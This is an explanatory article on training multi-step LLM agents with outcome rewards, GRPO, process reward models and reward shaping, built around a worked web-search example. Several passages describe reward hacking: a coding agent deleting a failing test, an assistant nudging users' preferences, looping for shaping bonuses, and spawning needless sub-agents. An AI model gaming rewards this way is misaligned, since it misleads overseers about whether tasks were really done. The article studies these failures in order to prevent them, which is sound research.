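# Process reward models, outcome rewards and label-free dense signals for training multi-step LLM agents

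## How multi-step agents are trained from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI applied it to large language models (LLMs) at scale in 2022 with InstructGPT, whose reward came from human preferences between answers. Developers then replaced the preferences with automatic checks of mathematical answers. From 2024 they applied the same methods to agents, which are LLMs that act over several turns, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results.

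The move to agents lengthened the gap between an action and its reward. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, estimates that an easy mathematics solution takes about 500 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Agents take 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The reward often comes only at the end and reflects only whether the agent succeeded or failed. Working out which actions led to that result is the problem of credit assignment.

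Some researchers train agents only on the final outcome and rely on a large number of attempts to separate good actions from bad. Others score each step, either with a separately trained model or by computing scores from the agent's own outputs. The latter method needs few extra resources but depends on the judgement of the model being trained. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that outcome-only signals become uninformative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by creating denser ones. Researchers disagree about whether the denser signals are any better.

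### A search agent with four tool calls

Suppose an agent whose only tool is web search is asked for the highest natural point in the country where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. In a successful attempt, the agent makes four searches. It searches for the architect and finds Jørn Utzon. It then searches for Utzon's birthplace and finds Copenhagen, so the country is Denmark. Its third search, for Denmark's highest hill, brings up an old travel page about Himmelbjerget, which people once thought was the highest. It then searches for survey heights, finds Møllehøj, and correctly gives that as its answer.

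The whole attempt, from question to answer, is a *trajectory*, or rollout. A *turn* is one action and the observation that follows, here a query and the page it returned. The *state* before a turn is the question plus all earlier queries and pages. Strictly, it also includes things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of the search index. The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. For an LLM agent, the policy is the model, and training means changing its weights.

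An *outcome reward* is a single number given at the end. Here it is 1 if the verifier, a program that compares the answer with a reference answer, finds a match, and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* is a number for an individual step, such as +1 for the search that identified Denmark and 0 for the one that turned up the travel page. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model trained to produce process rewards. A step is a turn for agents and a line of reasoning in mathematics.

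The *value* of a state, V(s), is the reward the policy can expect from that state onward. If the outcome reward is 1 or 0, this is the policy's chance of success. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected reward after taking action a in that state and following the policy from then on. The *advantage*, A = Q − V, is how much better the action is than the policy's average. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time once it knows the country is Denmark, and 80% of the time when its next query asks for survey heights, that query has an advantage of +0.3.

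### From a reward to an update

A policy-gradient method trains the agent on trajectories it samples itself, without giving it a list of correct actions to copy. For each action, the training program computes the change in the weights that would make that action more probable and multiplies it by a number measuring how good the action was. It then adds up the results and adjusts the weights accordingly. A positive number makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative number makes it less likely. The pages returned to the agent contribute nothing directly to the update because the policy did not write them.

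*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the policy-gradient theorem, which weights the gradient of each action's log-probability by the action's Q-value. Subtracting the state's value, V, from Q gives the advantage, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. Q is unknown in practice, so REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, replaces it with the total reward of the sampled trajectory, which is correct on average but varies a great deal. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used to train InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict values and clips each update so that the policy does not change too much at once.

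That second network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward sits on the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way to do without it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each task the trainer samples a group of G trajectories (64 per question in the original experiments) and gives trajectory i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

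where rᵢ is its reward. The group mean does the work of the value network: it is a rough estimate of the policy's chance on this task.

Suppose the search agent makes four attempts at the Utzon question:

- Rollout 1 is the success described above, with reward 1.
- Rollout 2 runs the same first three searches, believes the travel page and answers "Himmelbjerget". Reward 0.
- Rollout 3 takes Utzon's later home on Mallorca for his birthplace and answers with Spain's highest mountain. Reward 0.
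- Rollout 4 gets as far as Danish survey heights but answers "Yding Skovhøj", which is the taller hill only if one counts the burial mound on top. Reward 0.

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Rollout 1 gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Some versions, including the one in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), skip the division, so the values would be +0.75 and −0.25.

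Every turn of a rollout gets the same number. The useless third search in rollout 1 gets +1.73, the same as the fourth search, which found the answer. Rollout 4 was nearly right, but each of its turns gets −0.58, the same as each turn of the rollout that strayed onto the topic of Spain.

This is less of a problem than it may seem, because the same action can appear in several rollouts and the pushes add up. All four rollouts open with the same search for the architect, which gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, for a total of zero (ignoring the full objective's averaging over each output's length). That is about right for a step the policy never gets wrong. The search that established Denmark appears in rollouts 1, 2 and 4 and nets +0.58. But the search that led to the travel page appears in rollouts 1 and 2 and nets +1.15, twice as much. Such accidents are large within any one group but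 average out over many groups.

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, in which the task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In one failed attempt, the agent opens the cabinet, which is progress, and then drifts away. In another, it is already at the cabinet when it issues a pointless command to go there. An outcome reward gives both actions the same unfavourable credit, because all failed attempts at a task receive the same advantage. If every attempt in the group had failed, all the advantages would be zero.

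GRPO can also use process rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a PRM scores every step of every output, and the trainer standardises those scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores of the steps that end at or after that token. A low score for an agent's third search therefore lowers the advantage of the tokens in the first three searches but not the fourth.

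### Estimating what one turn was worth

The value of an intermediate state can be estimated directly, without a value network or a human judge, by letting the policy finish the task from that state several times and counting the successes. Zhang describes VinePPO, a variant of PPO that samples K continuations from a partial solution and uses their average reward as the value of that partial solution. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) describes a tree-shaped version, in which the trainer branches an existing answer at selected points and values each point by the average accuracy of its continuations.

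For rollout 1 of the search agent, with eight continuations from each state, the counts might come out like this:

| State | Successes out of 8 | Estimated value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2 | 0.25 | |
| After search 1 (Utzon) | 3 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| After search 2 (Denmark) | 4 | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| After search 3 (travel page) | 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| After search 4 (survey heights) | 7 | 0.875 | +0.625 |
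| After the answer | | 1 (actual reward) | +0.125 |

The changes add up to 0.75, which is what GRPO without the division gives to every turn of this rollout. Step values instead split that credit among the turns, and the turn with the travel page gets negative credit. Each change is only a one-sample estimate of the turn's advantage, because it depends partly on what the search engine happened to return.

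The estimates are noisy. With eight continuations on each side of search 3, the standard error of the drop there is about 0.23, nearly as large as the drop itself. Halving that error would take four times as many continuations, and grading this one trajectory already took 40. The estimates also depend on the policy that produced the continuations, so a later version of the agent that relies less on old travel pages would show a smaller drop at search 3.

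Replaying an agent's steps is harder than replaying a line of algebra. Zhang distinguishes feeding the earlier text back into the model from restoring the environment. For a search agent, the text is mostly enough as long as the index does not change, but an agent that has edited files needs a snapshot of the file system.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Rewarding an agent for progress, such as a rise in value, can teach it the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

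Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the extra rewards that avoid this. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and on each move from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. According to Yang and colleagues nearly all LLM training sets it to 1, and the argument is simplest in that case. Call the question s₀, the states after the four searches s₁ to s₄, and the end state s₅. The extra rewards then sum to

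[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₅) − Φ(s₄)] = Φ(s₅) − Φ(s₀)

since every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This is what "telescoping" means. The question is the same for every attempt, and the end state has a potential of zero by stipulation, so the total for every trajectory shifts by the same constant, −Φ(s₀). Whichever policy was best before is still best. With discounting the leftover is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) for a trajectory of T moves, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, and the argument goes through in the same way. The cyclist's trick no longer works, because no loop through the states yields a net gain, a point that Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes explicitly. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless one assumes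 more about the environment.

Klassen's notes contain a stronger statement, that for any policy, shaping lowers V(s) and Q(s, a) by the same amount, Φ(s), and so leaves the advantages unchanged. A learner with perfect estimates would therefore gain nothing from shaping, but a real learner benefits because it gets information sooner. If the potentials are the estimated values in the table, the shaped rewards are the table's last column, and the bad search immediately receives a reward of −0.25.

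The theorem requires that the potential Φ not depend on the policy, which matters for any potential computed from a model's own outputs. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that the classical proof takes Φ as fixed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that lets the potential change over time, as long as it is still zero at end states. Problems arise when the agent's own behaviour can change the terms left after the shaping rewards are summed. Suppose the potential is the model's confidence in whatever answer it is heading for, and it is not set to zero at the end. The sum then telescopes to final confidence minus initial confidence, which a policy can increase by becoming more confident without searching any better.

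*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that bonuses tied to the action, such as the log probability a model assigns to it, do not telescope. Zheng and colleagues estimate potentials from the average returns of rollouts that pass through the same state, and they state that their method does not guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy. Standardising shaped rewards within a group can also void this guarantee.

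Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that was rewarded for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, instead of completing the race.

### Two meanings of "label-free"

Researchers use "label-free" both for dense signals that need no step labels and for signals that need no correct answer, and the two kinds can fail in different ways.

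*TreeHCA* (2026) uses an *outcome-anchored* signal. After each turn, the trainer appends a fixed instruction asking for the answer, feeds in the reference answer, and records the model's average log probability for the answer's tokens. The turn's score is the change in this average. For the Utzon question, the probability of "Møllehøj" would presumably jump after the fourth search and perhaps dip after the travel page. This method requires a reference answer but no grades for individual searches.

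An *answer-free* signal doesn't need a reference answer. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) groups an agent's final answers by meaning, assigns each group a weight, and rewards a turn for raising the model's support for the group that contains its rollout's final answer. If all the weight falls on the correct answer, the formula reduces to the outcome-anchored signal. If most of the agent's rollouts agree on a wrong answer, such as Himmelbjerget, there is no reference answer to correct them.

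Unlike outcome rewards and label-free dense signals, process reward models (PRMs) need step labels for training. These labels can come from people or from sampled continuations, which are counted as successes by checking them against a reference answer. Once trained, a PRM can score new trajectories without a reference answer.

| Position | Step labels | Correct answer | Where the signal arrives |
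|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | No | Yes, or another check such as a test suite | Once, at the end |
| Process reward model | Yes | Only if the labels come from sampled continuations | At each step |
| Signal from the agent's own outputs, outcome-anchored | No | Yes, during training | At each turn |
| Signal from the agent's own outputs, answer-free | No | No | At each turn, or at the end for a majority vote |

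## The case for learned step-level reward models

People who favour process reward models (PRMs) point out that wrong reasoning can produce a right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? A language model that had learned only from final answers worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and answered 12. Because the answer is correct, an outcome reward makes every line of the solution more likely, including the false statement about days.

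Agents can be lucky in the same way. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) notes that trajectories with the same outcome reward may differ in whether recorded evidence supports their intermediate work. In the Utzon task, an agent that picked Møllehøj at random from a list of Danish hills would receive the same outcome reward as one that looked up the survey heights.

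With a score for each step, a trainer can see where an attempt went wrong and discourage that part. A search program can use the scores to stop a bad attempt early. Developers can also reward reasoning that people endorse, which they cannot do by checking only the final answer.

### From step labels to a score

Most PRMs are language models that developers have retrained as classifiers. The model reads the task and the steps so far, and after each step it outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the step is good. The training data are attempts with a label yᵢ for each step, 1 for good and 0 for bad. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

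L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

where rᵢ is the model's score for step i. A good step with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and the same step with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had their model predict a single label token after each step. Ordinary language-model training then works without changes, and one pass over a finished solution scores all its steps.

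The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of step label. Correctness labels record whether the step itself is valid, while value labels record how likely the attempt is to succeed from that point. A valid step can still have a low value if it doesn't lead toward a solution.

To compare whole attempts, a program has to combine the step scores into one number. If a PRM gives four steps 0.98, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, the product is about 0.50, the minimum is 0.60 and the last score is 0.90. The product is the natural choice if each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, because multiplying them gives the chance that the whole solution is correct. It also penalizes long attempts, since twenty steps at 0.97 each give only 0.54. The minimum reflects only the weakest step. The last score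 suits value labels because it already estimates the chance of success given all the steps so far, and an agent that has recovered from a detour should not still be penalized for it.

In Lightman and colleagues' main test the choice hardly mattered. The product picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the minimum 77.6%.

### Selecting attempts and training on scores

The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N selection, in which the policy makes N attempts and a program keeps the one the PRM scores highest. A search program can also use the PRM at every step, sampling several possible next steps and continuing from the one with the highest score. Neither method changes the policy's weights. The other use is training, where the scores become rewards.

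A PRM can be good at selection and still be a poor training reward. In selection, it ranks the outputs of a fixed policy, usually one similar to the policy that produced its training data, and a bad ranking affects only one task. In training, the policy shifts towards whatever scores well, including any errors the PRM overrates. The policy's outputs also become less like the PRM's training data, which makes the PRM's scores less reliable. Suppose one attempt in a thousand contains a flaw that the PRM scores highly. With best-of-8 selection, the flaw will appear among the candidates in fewer than 1% of tasks, but training can make it more common with each update.

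Liu and colleagues find in the literature that PRMs are often better than outcome-based reward models at selecting among attempts or guiding a search, provided the step scores are reliable. They find the advantage less clear in online reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes beat PRMs.

### Grade-school mathematics: similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among problems with a right final answer, how often human annotators found at least one mistake in the reasoning.

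They also trained two kinds of reward model. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and every step before it counted as correct. The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) also scored every step, but in its training data each step's label was whether the solution's final answer was right. At test time the policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

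| How the policy learned | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
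| Imitation, then training against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows support both sides. Training on final answers gave almost the same accuracy as imitating full human solutions, with one to four tokens of supervision per question instead of hundreds. But many more of its correct answers came from faulty solutions.

Surprisingly, the ORM did about as well as the PRM, although it was trained without step labels. The small differences in reasoning error between the last four rows are within the annotators' disagreement. The ORM's scores even matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The result is good evidence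 for learned step-level scores, but weaker evidence that people need to label the steps.

The same experiments tested the PRM as a training signal. At each step the policy proposed 96 continuations, the program kept the one with the highest PRM score, and the policy then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. This cut the policy's single-attempt error rate from 41.1% to 34.4%. Training on final answers alone cut it to 35.0%, and training against the ORM cut it to 31.2%, even though the PRM was slightly better than the ORM at choosing among samples.

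### Competition mathematics: a larger gap

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4 before any training on human feedback) and a harder set of problems (MATH). They trained their PRM on about 800,000 human step labels, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the DeepMind study. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the policy that wrote the solutions, so their results only cover choosing among its solutions.

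Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The ORM was only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM beat both at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose, which matters because a larger pool contains more bad solutions that a reward model might score too highly. On the easiest problems, the ORM became slightly less accurate as the pool grew, while the PRM's accuracy held steady. The PRM was also more accurate on recent school and competition exams, with 72.9% against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the majority vote. The researchers graded solutions by their final answers, so these figures include any that were right by luck.

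The large-scale comparison was not a clean one. The ORM had ten times as many training solutions, and the researchers had deliberately picked convincing wrong solutions for the PRM's labellers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their best PRM stood in for the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the supervision:

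- labels for each step, up to the first mistake, from the large PRM
- one label per solution from the large PRM, "correct" only if it accepted every step
- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

Training on step labels gave the best results at every data set size, followed by training on the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions, then on final-answer checks. Final-answer checks did worse than the verdicts because they reward lucky answers, which are correct but reached through faulty reasoning. The large PRM also supplied the step labels, so their advantage over its verdicts measures the benefit of knowing where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues consider the verdicts the fairer version of outcome supervision, since MATH may exaggerate the problem of lucky answers, but they leave the choice to the reader.

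"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the advantage of process supervision to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, so learning that another one failed provides little information. If 95% of attempts fail, it provides about 0.07 bits, and learning which of 16 equally likely steps contained the first mistake adds 4 bits. The paper also considers its results compatible with DeepMind's. In its data, a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, as DeepMind found, and process supervision does better as the number of labels grows.

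### Why an agent's step has no fixed label

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that, unlike lines of algebra, most agent actions can't be judged right or wrong without considering what comes after them. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can often press "back" and lose almost nothing. An agent that needs to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, even though this looks like a step away from the goal.

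Similarly, the third search in the Utzon example can't be labeled correct or incorrect, but the travel page it returned halved the agent's estimated chance of success. Because that change can be measured, PRMs for agents usually predict a Q-value, the chance of eventual success after an action.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, builds a training loop on this idea. It is an actor-critic method, in which one model acts and another, here the PRM, estimates how good the actions are. Each round has three stages:

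1. The current policy attempts the training tasks many times. For every state and action that occurs, the program averages the final rewards of the trajectories that passed through it. This gives a target Q̂ between 0 and 1, without human labels.
2. The PRM learns to predict Q̂ from the state and action. The loss is the cross-entropy above, with the fraction Q̂ in place of the 0-or-1 label.
3. The policy learns to choose actions with high PRM scores, minus a penalty for moving far from the previous round's policy. The PRM learned from that policy's trajectories, so its scores are most reliable nearby.

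Choudhury tested the loop on ALFWorld, the simulated household, with a model of 3 billion parameters. Its success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds, and to 91.0% when the PRM also chose among 16 candidate actions at each turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, reached 76.1% with the same prompt but without this training. The results show that a PRM can work as a training reward, although in one run success fell while the PRM's scores kept rising. Choudhury did not train the same model on outcome rewards alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the step scores added.

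A variant called InversePRM learns step scores without an outcome check, by distinguishing an expert's actions from the agent's own. With 10,000 expert demonstrations, it brought the same model to 86.6% in two rounds, while direct imitation of the demonstrations reached only 63.4%. Choudhury argues that an imitator struggles once it strays from the expert's path, whereas a policy that practises with step scores learns to recover.

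### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues also call their model AgentPRM, but they train it on two quantities. "Promise" is the Q-value. "Progress" is the advantage, the change in the chance of success that an action brings. They assume that the environment responds predictably and gives no reward before the end, in which case the advantage is the difference between one Q-value and the previous one. If M is the model's prediction, the loss for step t is

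½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

where β sets the weight of the progress term. A model that predicted every Q-value perfectly would bring both terms to zero, so the second term does not change the target. It changes which errors matter. Take the travel page, where the true values are 0.5 before and 0.25 after. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.35 are both 0.1 too high, but they get the drop exactly right and incur no progress loss. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.15 are equally far from the true values, but they nearly double the drop. When a program has to choose between actions, errors in the differences do more harm than a shared offset.

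The main test used beam search, which keeps several partial attempts and extends the best ones. With a 3-billion-parameter model and the widest search, AgentPRM succeeded on 76.0% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A PRM trained on promise alone, with simpler labels, reached 54.5%, and an ORM reached 57.0%. On TextCraft, a crafting game, AgentPRM reached 56.7%, the promise-only PRM 44.3% and the ORM 43.3%. On BabyAI, a grid world, AgentPRM and the promise-only PRM scored nearly the same. Each test had 100 tasks or fewer, so only the large gaps are informative.

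The WebShop results also show that widening the search can hurt performance when the scorer is bad. With a half-billion-parameter model, it lowered the success rate from 19.5% to 8.0% with the ORM but raised it from 30.5% to 62.5% with AgentPRM.

Removing the progress term made Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM worse, but Choudhury found no benefit from training a PRM on comparisons between actions instead of absolute values. He suggests that he had too little data, because few states came up often enough to compare actions. Xi and colleagues also used their model as a reward in a short reinforcement-learning test, where the policy improved more steadily than with the other learned reward models.

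### Checklists for web tasks

On the live web, an agent often cannot make several attempts and keep the best. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable plane ticket. A reward model that judges only finished attempts is too late to prevent a bad booking, so something has to judge each action before the agent takes it.

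The Web-Shepherd model first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. For each proposed action, it writes a short assessment and then estimates the probabilities of "Yes" (done) and "In Progress" for every item. An item's score is the probability of "Yes" plus half the probability of "In Progress", and the action's reward is the average score over the checklist. A checklist for the Utzon question might be to identify the architect, find his country of birth, and find that country's highest natural point. If the first two items are certainly done and the third has a 40% probability of being in progress, the reward is (1 + 1 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.73.

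Web-Shepherd's training data contain about 40,000 comparisons between an action from a human expert's demonstration and a different action proposed by a model. Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd on 165 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. At each turn GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions and the reward model chose one. Success rose from 23.64% to 34.55%. When GPT-4o-mini scored its own proposals with a checklist, success was only 24.24%, so the gain came from the specialised training and not just from having more options. *WebOperator* (2025) has since used the same kind of checklist to guide a tree search.

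Checklist progress is only a proxy for the chance of success. Kim and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave scrolling a low score when the next screen held the answer, or listed a filter that the website did not have. They did not train an agent on these rewards, leaving that to future work.

Most of these tests are also short. WebShop allowed 6 turns, BabyAI and TextCraft 20, and ALFWorld 30, while software agents averaged 64 turns in the setup Zhang describes. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) argues that estimating each step's value from repeated attempts, as earlier agent PRMs typically did, becomes infeasible on long, complex tasks. Some developers now write rubrics for the steps instead. Chen and colleagues cite SWE-TRACE, which does this for software engineering.

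### Judging the method as well as the result

The oldest argument for process supervision is about control. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning, notes that people often trust a result because they understand how it was produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched similar telescopes do so. The outcomes of policy decisions, or of forecasts made decades ahead, may come too late to train on. Where outcomes can be measured, a capable enough system will eventually find unintended ways to raise the measure.

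Uesato and colleagues apply this to an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction, which could get more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a supervisor instead scores each action as it happens, a later change in the user's preferences does not raise the score of the action that caused it, so training does not favour the nudge. A supervisor can also reject a step, such as a coding agent's decision to delete a failing test, even if every remaining test then passes.

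This argument applies only to PRMs that learn from judgements of the steps themselves, because only they can give a low score to a method that earns the reward. An accurate Q-value model would give the deletion a high score, since the deletion raises the chance of reward. The models of Choudhury and of Xi and colleagues learn from outcomes, so the flaws of the outcome check carry over to their scores.

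How training uses the scores also matters. DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO credits each action with the scores of later steps, so an early action that made the supervisor easier to please would still be rewarded. The stricter proposal rewards each action only with the supervisor's approval of that action. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, an essay that traces the idea through Ought and Paul Christiano, notes that the proposal is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

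Such supervision requires people who can tell a good step from a bad one. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with chip design, where a program can optimise a layout for power and area without anyone understanding why the layout works. Ought concedes that training a whole system on a single measure almost always gives better results on that measure, and that such systems displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Lightman and colleagues offer their results on MATH as a counterexample, because the method they consider safer also chose correct answers more often. They did not know whether that would hold outside mathematics.

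## The case for rewarding only the final outcome

A user who asks for Denmark's highest natural point wants the right answer, and an outcome reward depends only on whether the agent gives it. Where a program can check the result, checking takes few resources and nobody has to label any steps. Supporters of outcome rewards add that a learned step score is an estimate with errors the policy can learn to exploit, and that developers have to keep the scoring model up to date. They also argue that outcomes alone can separate good turns from bad ones, given enough attempts at the same task.

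### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's paper on its first major reasoning model, is the best-known statement of this position. DeepSeek used GRPO to train an early version, R1-Zero, with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer or code that passed its tests and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. DeepSeek gave the model no human solutions to imitate because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check and revise its own work, although DeepSeek did not reward it for doing so.

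An appendix gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek concedes that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers and guiding search, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results. But in large-scale reinforcement learning, DeepSeek found that their benefit was small compared with the extra computation they required.

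The appendix includes no measurements, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove that PRMs can't work. The difficulty it had in defining a step mostly disappears for agents, because each turn is a step with a clear beginning and end. But judging a step is harder for agents, for the reasons Xi and colleagues give.

The paper has some direct evidence of hacking, though from another kind of learned reward. To make R1 more helpful, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to hacking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains why learned rewards are fragile. The state is the whole text so far, so even a slight rewording produces a state the reward model has probably never seen.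 By contrast, a program that compares the final answer with a reference ignores all the text before it.

R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of its words that were in the target language. Even this simple reward slightly lowered performance, though it made the reasoning easier to read.

### What open-weight developers reward in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 still describe outcome checks as the main reward for tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, developers have returned to learned judges, though these mostly score whole attempts or finished products.

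*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains specialist models for different fields with GRPO. For tasks that are easy to verify, rules or test cases provide the reward. For other tasks, the model being trained scores trajectories against a rubric, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and act together. DeepSeek considers the resulting scores robust, but they are still learned scores, which DeepSeek avoided for reasoning tasks in 2025.

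The final V4 model learns through on-policy distillation, with more than ten specialists as teachers. It produces its own trajectories, and at each token it learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for every possible next token. This gives it a very dense signal without step labels, from teachers that learned partly from outcome rewards.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes using pass/fail tests as the reward for software tasks. Its pipeline takes a published bug fix, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the code to its earlier state. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code to serve as a reward. For web interfaces, where tests miss much of what users care about, a model operates the finished page in a browser and grades it against a rubric.

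The same paper weakens the claim that outcome checks need little maintenance. Some task descriptions were a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests checked for requirements that weren't in the description. The Qwen Team built an agent to filter out such tasks. Training on the remaining ones improved results on two software benchmarks and made little difference on a third. The team also monitors trajectories for cheating and concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves. Developers therefore have to keep rebuilding outcome checks too.

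Some developers add small process rewards. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can split a task among several sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the model's reward as the task outcome plus two bonuses, one for a real speed-up from parallel work and one for sub-agents that finish. Moonshot reduces both bonuses to zero during training so that the agent cannot keep earning them by starting needless sub-agents. *Agent World Model* (2026) checks the format of every tool call. A badly formed call ends the attempt with a reward of −1; otherwise, the reward depends only on the outcome.

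*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) criticizes most methods for training agents for relying heavily on outcome rewards.

### Step credit from sampled continuations

The table for the Utzon search gives a value for each state, estimated from eight continuations. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced this method for training language models in *VinePPO* (2024). They had noticed that GRPO often does as well as PPO, even though only PPO has a value network to distinguish between steps.

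To find out why, they estimated the true value of each step in a set of mathematical solutions by running 256 continuations from that step. For most of the training, PPO's value network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO but replaces this network with sampled continuations, normally nine from each state. A step's advantage is the change in estimated value, as in the last column of the Utzon table. This estimate is correct on average even with a single continuation per state. The policy doesn't train on the continuations.

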